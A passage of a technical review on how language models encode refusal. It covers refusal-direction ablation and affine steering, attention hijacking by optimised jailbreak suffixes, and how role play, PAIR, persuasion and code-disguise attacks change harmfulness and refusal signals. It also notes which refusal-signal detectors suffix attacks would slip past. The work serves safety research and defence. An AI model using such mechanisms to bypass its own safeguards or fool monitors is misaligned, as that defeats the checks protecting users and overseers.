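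PCA is also a poor proxy for linear methods in general. It finds the directions of largest variation, which might come from topic or length, and can discard a small but perfectly reliable difference between the groups. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3 1.7B, using questions the model couldn't answer correctly. A linear probe separated refusals from wrong answers well, but its direction did not lie in the plane shown by a two-component PCA plot. Hildebrandt and colleagues didn't compare linear and nonlinear classifiers on the full activations, which would be the fair comparison.

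The family differences depend on the method too. Bloom looks like an early-layer model under PCA and a late-layer model under t-SNE and UMAP.

A more basic problem is that the study compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, not refused prompts with answered ones. It reports no refusal rates and changes no activations, so it can't show that any of these shapes affects refusal. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, and in Qwen2 0.5B the best PCA separation came at the first layer. Separation that early seems much more likely to reflect differences in vocabulary than a decision to refuse.

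A better test of shape is to fit a curved surface to a model's activations and compare distances along the surface with straight-line distances, as Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) did in *Curveball Steering*. In a flat space, the ratio of the two distances would be close to 1, and they found ratios well above 1 for many pairs of points. But their fitting method lengthens paths through regions with little data, so gaps between clusters could also raise the ratio, even without curvature.

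They also tested whether following the curve steers a model better than a straight push. On Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, against 16 for the straight push. The straight push was much better at making the same model rude or humorous. They did not test either method on refusal.

### Is the boundary flat?

The boundary between harmful and harmless prompts looks nearly flat. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts from the activations of four models with up to 30 billion parameters. Many of the test prompts were written to disguise the harm. A fifth-degree polynomial probe, which can draw a curved boundary, beat the linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.35 points on F1, a measure of classification accuracy out of 100. On Gemma 3 27B, the polynomial probe scored 88.86 and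 the linear probe 88.03. Gains reached 10% for particular categories of harm on some models, so the boundary may bend in places. However, the probes were tested on whether the prompt was harmful, not on whether the model refused it.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) used labels closer to refusal. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. Their dataset has 10,800 attempts, 300 more than 35 × 300, so it probably includes the plain requests too. The models were Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

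The probes read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On balanced data, where guessing gives 50%, their accuracy was above 80% for the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen. Kirch and colleagues describe the difference in accuracy between linear and nonlinear probes as modest. If the boundary were strongly curved, the nonlinear probes should have done much better.

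The accuracy may be less impressive than it looks, because all the attack methods appeared in both the training and the test data, and some worked far more often than others. On Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the method and predicting its usual result.

Kirch and colleagues held out each of the ten most successful attack methods in turn and tested the probes on it. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing. Only Ministral was a consistent exception. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt rather than one universal direction.

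The probes' failure to transfer to unfamiliar attacks is a difficulty for the single-direction account. If every successful jailbreak lowered the same signal, a linear probe could in principle find that signal and use it on attacks it hadn't seen. But the probes may have learned the quirks of each method because those were easier to learn, and Kirch and colleagues accept that a universal signal could exist which their probes missed. The result is evidence that jailbreaks differ from one another, but it doesn't favour a curved boundary, since the nonlinear probes also failed to transfer.

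Their case for nonlinearity rests more on interventions. They used each probe to guide changes to the middle layer's activations, toward either compliance or refusal, and tested the models on 100 plain harmful requests. Changes guided by a small neural network had the largest effects. Those toward compliance nearly doubled the attack success rate, and those toward refusal reduced harmful answers more than a simple round of safety fine-tuning did. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

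However, the two versions differed in more than linearity. The linear version added the same vector to every token, while the nonlinear version adjusted each activation until the probe's prediction had moved far enough. Suppose two requests have probe scores of 2 and 10, and a score below 0 flips the model's behaviour. Subtracting 5 from both gives −3 and 5, so only the first flips. Adjusting each by the amount it needs flips both, even though the boundary in this example is linear.

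The nonlinear version also had more settings to choose from, 24 in each direction compared with five for the linear version. A test of whether curvature matters would need a linear version that also adapts to each activation.

### Do later layers combine signals nonlinearly?

The most suggestive evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for sets of latents that, when suppressed, made Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B answer harmful requests. Oddly, most of the latents they found had not been active on those requests (77 of 110 on Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 on Gemma).

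When the researchers suppressed only the active latents, the share of the 861 requests that they could jailbreak fell from about 70% to 43% on Llama and from 33% to 12% on Gemma. Leaving out the inactive latents should have made no difference, because suppressing a latent that is already off should do nothing. The researchers infer that suppressing the active latents lets inactive ones switch on and take their place.

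That would be a nonlinear interaction relevant to refusal, but part of the nonlinearity could come from the autoencoder, because a latent registers as active only above some threshold. If the threshold is 5 and a linear change moves the underlying quantity from 4 to 6, the latent appears to switch on suddenly. Measuring the quantity below the threshold would show whether the change in the model was that abrupt.

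### The neutral point need not be zero

Some failures that look nonlinear can be explained more simply by a wrong choice of neutral point, the value along the refusal direction that means "no refusal". Ablation sets the component along this direction to zero, but Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that there is no reason for zero to be neutral. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant sets the neutral point.

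They take the average harmless activation, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$, as neutral. Their version of ablation moves the component to its value there:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top x + \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

In the earlier example with $\hat{r}$ = (0.8, 0.6), shifting every activation 10 units along $\hat{r}$ moves the harmless average to (9, 6), with a component of 10.8 along $\hat{r}$, and the harmful average to (13, 9), with a component of 15.8. The difference in means is still (4, 3), so the method finds the same direction.

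A harmful request at (14, 8) has a component of 16. Ordinary ablation moves it to (1.2, −1.6), whose component is 0. That is 10.8 below the harmless average, more than twice the distance between the two groups, and the resulting activation may be unlike any the model has produced before. The affine version removes only 5.2 and gives (9.84, 4.88), whose component is 10.8, the same as an average harmless request.

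Ablation can also change a harmful request too little. If the average component along the refusal direction were −4 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, setting it to 0 would barely change a typical harmful request and would push harmless requests towards refusal. This might contribute to Winninger's weak results on the larger Qwen 3 models, and trying the affine version on them would be an easy way to check.

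Marshall and colleagues tested affine steering on ten models. The clearest benefit was on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, which produced gibberish under ordinary ablation but coherent answers under affine steering. On Llama-3 8B, affine steering controlled refusal more consistently than adding the refusal vector alone. With addition alone, the model was more likely to refuse harmful prompts than harmless ones at the same setting.

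The control still wasn't perfect. It worked best when the researchers pushed the component somewhat past the harmless average to get answers and somewhat past the harmful average to get refusals. They suggest that the steering vector may be flawed or that a linear edit may not erase refusal completely.

The affine account is more a correction to the single-direction account than an alternative to it, because it keeps one direction and a flat boundary and changes only the zero point. It is also compatible with there being several directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* defines refusal as an average offset plus further directions along which individual harmful prompts vary.

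### Why linear control doesn't prove a linear code

Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal on and off with one vector, but this doesn't establish that refusal is encoded linearly. Suppose that in the original example, before the shift, the model refuses whenever an activation is more than 3 units from the origin. The boundary is a circle, so the code is nonlinear.

Both of the 2024 experiments succeed. Ablating $\hat{r}$ moves the harmful request from (6, 2) to (1.2, −1.6), which is 2 units from the origin, and the model answers. Steering moves the average harmless request from (1, 0) to (5, 3), which is 5.8 units from the origin, and the model refuses.

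To detect the circle, you'd have to push the other way. Subtracting the refusal vector from the harmless request gives (−3, −3), about 4.2 units from the origin, so the model refuses again. If refusal were encoded linearly, this push would make refusal less likely. Llama-3 8B still answered when Marshall and colleagues pushed half a vector past the harmless average, but in the circular model that push is too short to cross the boundary.

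Under a code like this, the single-direction account would give a necessary condition for a jailbreak but not a sufficient one. In the circular model, the component along $\hat{r}$ must fall to 3 or below for a jailbreak to succeed. But an activation at (3, −4) has a component of 0 and the model still refuses, because the activation is 5 units from the origin. Failed attacks with a low refusal signal would then be unsurprising, and Lin and colleagues saw something similar on Llama-3 8B.

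The account fails differently for the earlier model with two thresholds, because an attack on that model can succeed without changing the component along $\hat{r}$. So a defender can't determine what a monitor would miss from the fact that refusal is nonlinear alone.

If the refusal boundary is curved, the shortest path across it varies between requests, and a fixed vector is only an average of those paths. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that steering is reliable when the activation differences between the two prompts in each pair point in similar directions across pairs. Researchers could check whether this is true for refusal without knowing the boundary's shape.

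Experiments on real models also suggest that we can learn little about how a model encodes refusal from how well a direction controls it. Joad and colleagues found that their 11 directions had similar effects and concluded that refusal's internal structure is "invisible to linear control". Kazei found three directions in Qwen3 1.7B, between 50° and 81° apart, that each turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of those openings became actual refusals, and forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, worked just as well.

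## Do optimised suffixes work by suppressing one direction?

Optimised suffixes usually look like nonsense, so researchers have to look inside the model to learn why they work. Arditi and colleagues did this, and their findings are the clearest support for the single-direction account.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tests one suffix that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses. Each instruction was run on its own, with the suffix, and with a fresh random suffix of the same length, to control for the effect of appending any text. The experiment also included 128 harmless instructions for comparison.

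The cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction, measured at each layer, was very high for the plain harmful instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the optimised suffix, it fell to roughly the level of the harmless instructions.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the model behind this drop. They projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction to measure how much the head directly contributes to the refusal signal, and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. These heads normally attend to the request, but with the optimised suffix they attended mostly to the suffix and contributed far less to the refusal signal.

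### From one suffix to 40,000

The experiment is well controlled, but it covers only one suffix on one small model. The suffix was also unusual, because the researchers had identified it as universal (effective on many different requests) for that model. The experiment doesn't show whether weaker suffixes behave the same way, or whether a suffix that fails leaves the refusal signal unchanged.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, 40,000 in all. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't optimised for, giving 990,000 combinations per model.

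For each combination, they measured the suffix push, which is how far the suffix moved the activation away from the refusal direction, and the orthogonal shift, which is how far the activation moved at right angles to that direction. The earlier attack on the made-up model with two thresholds, which moved the activation from (6, 2) to (4.8, 3.6), has a push of 0 and an orthogonal shift of 2.

If the single-direction account is right, the push should predict success and the orthogonal shift should matter little. The table, converted from the published regression coefficients, shows how the odds of success change when one quantity rises by a standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. A value of 2 means the odds double.

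| Model | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Plain request's alignment with refusal | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21 | 1.3 | 0.28 | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Llama-2 7B | 37 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.84 (not significant) | 19% |

On all four models, the push predicted success better than the orthogonal shift did. If a suffix had a 1% chance of working on a request to Qwen, increasing the push by one standard deviation would raise that chance to about 18%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase would raise it to only about 3%, and the measured quantities together explained only 19% of the variation. So the 2024 result extends well beyond one suffix, but it fits some models much better than others.

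The small role of the orthogonal shift is weaker evidence for the account than it looks. The measure combines movement in thousands of directions into a single distance, so a shift along a second refusal direction counts the same as an equally long shift along a direction unrelated to refusal. A second direction could therefore matter a lot without having much effect on the measure.

These results are also correlations. A suffix with a large push probably does other things to the model, any of which could be why it works. In a more direct test, Ball and colleagues reworded the requests and checked whether versions closer to the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak. They were, but only slightly, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

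### Attention hijacking

The change in attention that Arditi and colleagues saw in eight heads may be a more basic effect than the drop in the refusal signal. An attention head gives every token it can read a score $s_i$, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Because the attention weights have a fixed total, a suffix can take attention away from the request without changing the request's score. If a head gives the request a score of 2 and a template token a score of 0, the request gets 88% of the attention. Adding a suffix with a score of 4 reduces the request's share to 12%.

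Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this loss of attention to the request in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each attention head, they divided the attention the request gets during an attack by the attention it gets with no added text. On Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search for a suffix to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so prompt length can't explain that fall. The other three models showed the same pattern.

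Attention weights don't show how much a token affects the result, since a head can attend strongly to a token and take little from it. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, therefore measured what each token actually contributes. Let $y_i$ be the vector that token $i$ adds to the last template token through attention at one layer, and let $y$ be the sum of all these vectors. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is:

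$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\right)^{\top} y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, 1), the total is (4, 2), whose squared length is 20. The suffix has a dominance of (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.7, and the request has a dominance of 0.3. The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. When a suffix has much higher dominance than the rest of the prompt, Ben-Tov and colleagues say it hijacks the context.

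Most of their experiments used Gemma 2 2B. They generated 1,200 suffixes for it, each optimised for a single request, and compared a sample of 100 with other kinds of added text, including random words, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. The optimised suffixes had about one and a half times the dominance of any other kind, and in successful attacks the request contributed very little.

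The researchers also tested whether the jailbreak depends on this flow of information from the suffix to the template tokens. Blocking it in 1,000 successful attacks made nearly all of them fail. Blocking only the flow from the suffix to the first words of the answer rarely did. When the researchers started the model's answer with words of agreement, blocking the flow to the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix does more than get the model to open with "Sure".

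The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of runs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made the failed attack succeed in most pairs. The attention outputs at these few tokens are therefore usually enough to determine whether an attack succeeds, at least on Gemma.

### Stronger hijackers work on more requests

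Some optimised suffixes jailbreak far more requests than others. Ben-Tov and colleagues define a suffix's universality as the share of 741 harmful requests that it jailbreaks. Most of the Gemma suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

The researchers compared the universality of 350 of these suffixes with their dominance, averaged over a set of harmful requests. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two rankings agreed perfectly, was 0.55 at layer 20 and close to zero in the earliest and last layers. Results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B were similar.

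A correlation of 0.55 is moderate, so hijacking explains only part of why some suffixes work more widely than others. But the pattern also appeared when the analysis was limited to requests the model had refused. This suggests that dominance is not just one of the many changes in activations that a successful jailbreak might cause.

It also suggests that the suffix in the 2024 experiment was unrepresentative. Universal suffixes hijack attention most strongly, so a typical suffix would probably cause a smaller shift than Arditi and colleagues saw.

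If hijacking makes the attacks work, weakening it should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by attention weight and reduced each of the top 1% to a tenth of its size. This can be done without knowing whether a prompt contains a suffix. They tested the method on about 1,500 attack prompts per model and checked for side effects with AlpacaEval, which rates answers to ordinary requests, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

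| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 | 9.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 | 56.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.7 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |

The paper's text reports a reduction of up to tenfold, but the largest in these figures is about 6.4-fold. That is still a big effect for a loss of one or two points on the other tests. It also shows that the attacks rely heavily on a few strong contributions.

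Hu and colleagues tried a different defence, which sharpens attention by widening the gaps between attention scores. They tested it on prompts from four attack methods. Every prompt had succeeded before, and the defence cut the average success rate to 51%. Answer quality on ordinary requests fell from 83.2 to 80.7.

This is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because sharpening increases attention to whichever token already has the highest score. In the example with scores of 2, 0 and 4, doubling all the scores cuts the request's share of attention from 12% to about 2%. Hu and colleagues accept that attention may sometimes concentrate on the attack text, and suggest that the attack could then fail because the model loses the content of the request. A lower success rate therefore doesn't show that attention has returned to the request.

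### Is the weaker refusal signal a cause or a consequence?

A suffix comes after the request, and attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the suffix cannot change the activations on the request's tokens. Any information about harm that the model computes at those tokens is still present during the attack.

This suggests that the suffix in the 2024 result may stop information about the request from reaching the answer-start position, leaving the model with less to build the refusal signal from. Suppose that a head giving all its attention to the request would add 5 to the refusal signal, while the template and suffix tokens add nothing. In the attention example, the head adds 0.88 × 5 = 4.4 without the suffix and 0.12 × 5 = 0.6 with it. The head's contribution falls by about 86%, even though the suffix itself subtracts nothing from the signal.

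A suffix could also cancel the signal directly. Suppose the suffix has the same score as the request, so each gets 47% of the attention. If the suffix contributes −5 where the request contributes 5, the signal is 0. The request still gets almost half the attention, so other information about it can get through.

There is some evidence for both blocking and cancellation. The attention shifts fit blocking, but Yin and colleagues found that the attack text itself lowered the scores of the weakened heads, which looks more like cancellation. Their sample mixed suffixes with other kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how much of this finding applies to suffixes.

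Blocking also can't be complete, because the model goes on to answer the request. Information about the request may be missing only at the answer-start position, with the model attending directly to the request once it starts writing. Or the information may arrive through the suffix, since suffix tokens can attend to the request in early layers and template tokens can then attend to the suffix. The dominance score would count this information as the suffix's contribution, because it measures which tokens a contribution comes from, not what it is about.

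Researchers could test whether the answer-start position still contains other information about the request, such as whether it concerns chemistry or finance. They could train a topic probe on ordinary prompts, then run it on prompts with optimised suffixes and with random suffixes of the same length. If the optimised suffix removes the topic along with the refusal signal, it is blocking information about the request in general, whereas an attack that removes the refusal signal but leaves the topic is more selective.

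That would show what the suffix disrupts, but not whether the refusal signal matters for the outcome. The weaker signal could be a consequence of hijacking and still be the reason the model complies. To test this, researchers would need to restore attention to the request while holding the refusal signal at its low value. If the model then refused, the request would have another way to trigger refusal. If it kept complying, the hijacking would work through the refusal direction.

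Yu and colleagues restored the refusal signal, and the success of their test suggests that the signal plays an important part in whether an attack works. Ben-Tov and colleagues made attacks fail by blocking the suffix, but this also let the refusal signal recover, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. They also leave open how the directions that hijacking amplifies relate to the refusal directions in earlier work.

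Whichever of the two readings is right, a detector that reads the refusal signal at the answer-start position will miss a suffix attack that lowers that signal. A detector could instead check the request's own tokens, whose activations are the same with or without the suffix. It would have to scan the whole prompt, because the boundary between the request and the suffix isn't known in advance.

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, as Zhao and colleagues argue, two findings that seem to conflict can both be right. Earlier work by Andy Zou and colleagues found that suffixes barely changed the model's representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues, who point out the contrast, found that suffixes caused a large drop along the refusal direction.

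### Do suffixes weaken the link between harm and refusal?

Yeo and colleagues also studied how a suffix affects the link from harm latents to refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They couldn't get optimised nonsense suffixes to work on either model. Ben-Tov and colleagues got them to work on both, so the problem was probably in Yeo and colleagues' search. Yeo and colleagues instead used another method's readable suffixes, which present the request as fiction or satire. Their results may not carry over to nonsense suffixes.

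Researchers added a suffix to a harmful request one token at a time and measured how much the refusal latents dropped. At each step, they also reversed the harm latents to see how much further the refusal latents would fall. In their Gemma example, a word that framed the request as fiction caused a large drop in the refusal latents. After that word, reversing the harm latents had much less effect.

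On average, the full suffix reduced the refusal latents by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama. Reversing the harm latents without a suffix reduced the refusal latents by 50% on Gemma and 49% on Llama. Yeo and colleagues conclude that some suffix tokens affect the refusal latents in a similar way to suppressing the harm latents. This would fit the idea that a suffix interferes with the step between recognising harm and refusing.

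But reversing the harm latents could have a smaller effect with a suffix simply because there is less refusal activity left to remove. Suppose the refusal latents start at 100 and reversing the harm latents always halves them. Without a suffix, they fall by 50. If the suffix has already reduced them to 28, they fall by only 14, even though the link is as strong as before. We could conclude that the suffix weakens the link only if reversing the harm latents removed a smaller share of the remaining refusal activity.

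### Suffixes can reach a second direction

Ball and colleagues measured the push along a single difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether text could also affect the first independent refusal direction they had found. A direction can control refusal when a researcher edits the activations even if the model never uses that direction when reading a prompt.

Adding optimised suffixes to harmful requests greatly reduced how strongly the independent direction appeared in the model's activations. The suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

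This shows that a prompt can lower the second direction, but the researchers selected the suffixes partly for that effect, and an ordinary optimised suffix might not have it. The comparison also covers only this independent direction, so the usual refusal signal may have fallen at the same time and caused some of the jailbreaks. The matching 36% rates are suggestive but could be a coincidence.

Measuring both directions on ordinary suffixes, such as the 40,000 from Ball and colleagues, would be fairly easy. If suffixes cancel one particular signal, the independent direction should stay mostly intact. If they instead block information about the request, both directions should weaken together, since even independent directions can rely on the same information.

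## Do role play, persuasion and rewriting work by suppressing refusal?

An optimised suffix leaves the request unchanged and adds text after it. Role play presents the request as part of a story or a job, while persuasion and rewriting change its wording. These attacks could weaken the model's internal signal that the request is harmful, as well as its signal to refuse. Models represent harmfulness and refusal at least partly separately, so researchers can check which signal an attack lowers.

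If the single-direction account is right, the refusal signal should be low whenever one of these attacks succeeds, whatever happens to the harmfulness signal.

### Do successful jailbreaks still register as harmful?

Zhao and colleagues examined three kinds of successful jailbreak: optimised suffixes, persuasive rewordings, and handwritten templates containing a harmful request. They scored each prompt for harmfulness at the request position and for refusal at the answer-start position, using the same comparison of group averages as in their other tests. Positive scores indicate harmfulness and refusal, respectively.

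Suffixes and templates generally turned the refusal score negative, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness score negative, as though the request were harmless.

The researchers also used the harmfulness score as a detector that flags any prompt with a positive score. Every jailbreak prompt in this test had already worked on the model, so the detector's accuracy is also the percentage of successful jailbreaks that still registered as harmful:

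| Model | Optimised suffixes | Persuasion | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

On Llama-2, successful persuasion prompts registered as harmless most often, at 58.4%. On Qwen2, the rate was higher for templates (46.5%) than for persuasion (25%). So the type of attack doesn't determine what happens to the harmfulness signal. The suffix figures are informative only if the measured token comes after the suffix, since a suffix can't change activations at earlier tokens.

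These percentages also depend on the cutoff. Zhao and colleagues used zero, but they accept that another value may be best because the two groups overlap.

Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, did much worse on persuasion, flagging between 0% and 17.8% of the successful persuasive prompts. Persuasion may cause classifiers in general to miss harmful requests. But any attack that rewrites a request can also make it milder, and a low harmfulness score would then be correct for the new prompt.

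### Three attacks, three patterns

*HARC*, a study from July 2026, compared attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It takes its name from a training method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. The researchers first extracted a harmfulness direction at the request position and a refusal direction at the answer-start position, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They then extracted two more directions from the answer itself, averaging the activations over its first 32 tokens:

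- The answer's harmfulness direction runs from harmless answers to harmful ones. The researchers got the harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction.
- The answer's refusal direction runs from those harmful answers to refusals.

At layer 12 of Llama, all four directions largely overlapped. By layer 27, each prompt direction still aligned with the matching answer direction, but the harmfulness and refusal directions had become nearly perpendicular. The researchers compared the attacks at layer 27.

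They chose three attacks that work in different ways. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR uses an attacker model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task. Successful attacks on Llama gave these patterns:

| Prompt | Harmfulness at the request | Refusal at answer start | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
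| DAN (persona) | High | Low | High |
| PAIR (iterative rewriting) | Below zero | High | High |
| CodeAttack (code) | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts | Moderate |

Only DAN matches the simplest version of the idea that attacks suppress refusal without hiding the harm. PAIR produced the opposite pattern, and CodeAttack lowered both the refusal and harm signals.

The code pattern also appeared in Qwen, but the results for PAIR are unclear. One appendix reports moderate to high harmfulness and refusal signals for PAIR prompts, while another reports that PAIR made the harmfulness signal negative in both models. These can't both be true of the same layers. The researchers also measured only successful attacks, so we can't tell from their data whether failed attempts look different.

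### Does refusal return too late?

While the model was answering, the signals for DAN and PAIR looked like those for plain harmful prompts. For DAN, the refusal signal returned after the model had started to comply. For PAIR, the refusal signal was already active, and the harmfulness signal returned. The researchers conclude that the model detects the harm while writing, but too late to switch to refusing.

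This would explain why a model sometimes adds warnings to an answer it shouldn't have given. However, the comparison used the answer token where each class of prompt had its strongest activation, which makes a strong signal easier to find. This choice may matter for CodeAttack, whose refusal signal on Llama looked moderate in this comparison, but an appendix reports a negative signal in the late layers.

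It is also odd that jailbroken answers had a strong refusal signal. The answer's refusal direction was built to separate refusals from harmful answers, so a jailbroken answer should fall on the harmful side. The direction may partly detect harmful subject matter, which refusals and harmful answers share.

The Qwen results give some support for this. At layer 27, Qwen's two answer directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.27 for Llama, so much of the late refusal signal on Qwen could just be the harmfulness signal.

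### Can a jailbreak succeed while the refusal signal is high?

PAIR is the hardest case for the single-direction account. A threshold can explain why some attacks lower the refusal signal and still fail, but not why a model would answer while the signal is high. If that happens, the jailbreak didn't require a drop in the signal.

The result also conflicts with earlier evidence from Yu and colleagues. In their tests, successful rewriting attacks shifted activations away from refusal, and restoring the refusal signal made these attacks fail much more often.

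The choice of layer might explain the disagreement. In Llama-3 8B, the 2024 method picked a direction from layer 12, and *HARC* found that harmfulness and refusal overlap strongly around that layer in Llama 3.1. A rewrite that lowers harmfulness could therefore also lower the refusal signal there, while the signal at layer 27 stays high. If the layer-12 signal has more effect on whether the model refuses, PAIR would fit the single-direction account.

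A high signal could also be below the level needed for refusal. *HARC* doesn't report a threshold or change the activations on the jailbreak prompts to see which signal matters.

A better test would be to raise only the harmfulness signal on successful PAIR prompts, while holding the refusal signal at its existing value. If the model then refused, harmfulness would be able to cause refusal by some route that the measured direction doesn't capture. Researchers would also need to check that each rewrite still asks for the same harmful information, because a model can answer a milder question even when its refusal signal works normally.

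### What happens when training couples the two signals?

*HARC* then fine-tuned the models so that harmful prompts would activate both the harmfulness and refusal signals, and harmless prompts would activate neither. If an attack suppresses only one signal, the other should help trigger refusal. The training applied this coupling to the prompt and the start of the answer. It also included example refusals and penalized changes to the model's responses to harmless requests.

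The next table separates the effects of these parts. Its scores are average harmfulness ratings from a judge model, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The study calls this measure an attack success rate, but a score of 0.470 doesn't mean that 47% of attacks succeeded. The persuasion attack, PAP, rewords requests using persuasion techniques.

| Training | Llama, PAIR | Llama, persuasion | Llama, code | Qwen, PAIR | Qwen, persuasion | Qwen, code |
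|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.350 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.417 |
| Example refusals only | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.455 | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.505 |
| Refusals, ordinary answers preserved | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.390 | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.490 |
| With coupling in the prompt | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.270 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.270 |
| With coupling in the prompt and answer | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.340 |

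Training on example refusals alone greatly reduced the success of PAIR and persuasion attacks. It also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. Llama's refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions rose from 10.9% to 23.9%. The full method brought that rate down to 3.5%.

The third row is the fairest baseline for judging the coupling itself, because it includes all the other parts of the training. Adding coupling in both places lowered the average for these three attacks from 0.233 to 0.120 on Llama and from 0.400 to 0.173 on Qwen. That is a substantial improvement, but much smaller than the overall reduction from the untrained models, which was more than fourfold.

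Coupling in the prompt alone did about as well as coupling in both the prompt and the answer. The average was the same on Llama and slightly better on Qwen, at 0.147. So the signals that appear during the answer don't seem to add much protection on average.

The training helped least against CodeAttack. It moved DAN and PAIR prompts towards the plain harmful prompts in the space of the two signals, but CodeAttack prompts stayed near the harmless ones. The researchers explain that coupling can strengthen an existing signal but can't create one where the model detects almost no harm.

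The result fits the three patterns, though not perfectly. Coupling still lowered CodeAttack's rating by 26% on Llama and 31% on Qwen, so something changed that the two signals didn't capture. DAN, the attack with the clearest drop in refusal, wasn't among the attacks that the researchers rated before and after training.

### Are these signals tracking harm or register?

The directions might partly track a prompt's tone and style. *HARC* took its harmful prompts from AdvBench, which consists mostly of short, blunt instructions, and its harmless ones from UltraChat, which consists of conversations. A direction that separates the two sets can pick up bluntness as well as harm. If it does, role play or polite rewriting that makes a request sound less blunt will weaken the signal, even if the model detects the harm just as well.

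The results for PAIR make this worry more serious. Its prompts had a lower harmfulness signal than ordinary harmless prompts, and the gap was among its largest in the first few layers, where activations still depend heavily on individual words. The researchers suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded text.

Comparing a harmful request with a matched harmless one can remove the effect of register. Suppose the signal is the sum of a harm part and a register part. The signal is 5 + 1 = 6 for a plain harmful request and 0 + 1 = 1 for a matched harmless one. If role play changes the register part to −3 for both, the signals fall to 2 and −3, but the difference between them is still 5. If role play also shrinks that difference, a uniform change in register can't be the whole explanation.

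Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used this kind of control. They took harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They put both versions inside the same four role-play wrappers, which give the model a role, a scenario and a task.

Depending on the model and benchmark, refusal rates for harmful requests were 41.0% to 99.4% without a wrapper and 0% to 10.4% with one, averaged over the wrappers.

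For each model, the researchers subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on their harmful counterparts. Write $r$ for this difference without role play and $\delta$ for the difference with it. The share of the original contrast that survives is:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta^\top r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

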